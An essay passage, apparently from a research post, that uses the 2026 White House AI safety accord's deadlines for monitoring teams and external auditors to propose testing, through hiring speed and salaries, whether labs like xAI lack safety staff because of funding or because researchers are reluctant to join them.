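On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on AI safety practices (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). In December they agreed on deadlines. Each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for its technical safety controls.

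A company with a large safety staff may not need to hire anyone, but one with few safety staff should have to create posts. xAI reportedly had only two or three safety staff in early 2026. Suppose it advertises 20 monitoring posts in January. If it fills them by spring at about the salaries Anthropic pays, its earlier shortage probably came from a lack of funding, which supports the demand channel. If most are still empty in the summer, or xAI has to pay 50% more than Anthropic for similar people, researchers' reluctance to work there was probably part of the reason.

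Slow hiring and high pay for safety researchers would count as evidence only relative to the same company's other jobs. If a lab pays all its engineers 50% more than its rivals, it isn't compensating safety researchers for its leader's opinions. Salaries for safety researchers may also rise everywhere for other reasons, so companies that didn't sign the accord could serve as a further comparison.

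The most obvious weakness is that a company can form a safety team just by giving existing security or trust-and-safety staff a new title. If Meta announced a team of 60 in January and 50 of them had been doing the same work the previous September, the accord would have added at most ten people. Public career profiles saved before the accord could reveal much of this relabeling, if people keep them up to date.

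The commitments are also voluntary, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". If companies can decide for themselves what counts as a team, a worried leader may build a large one while an unworried leader appoints three people. Team size would then depend on leaders' beliefs again, though how quickly each company filled its posts would still be informative.

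Several companies hiring at once will also compete with each other and with the auditors for the same people, so safety posts may stay open for months even at labs that researchers admire. An unworried leader who signs the accord and pays for a team may start to look more worried, which could attract researchers who would have refused to apply in September. That would make hiring easier and hide some of the reluctance the test is meant to detect.

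Applicants for monitoring jobs may also care less about the chief executive's views than alignment researchers do. If so, quick hiring for those jobs at xAI would be weak evidence that alignment researchers would join the company.

The test would need each company's safety job postings, the date it filled each one, the pay it offered, and the previous employer of each person it hired. Epoch AI's archive covers only Anthropic and OpenAI, so unless someone is also saving the listings of Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, it may be impossible to work out how long their new posts stayed open.
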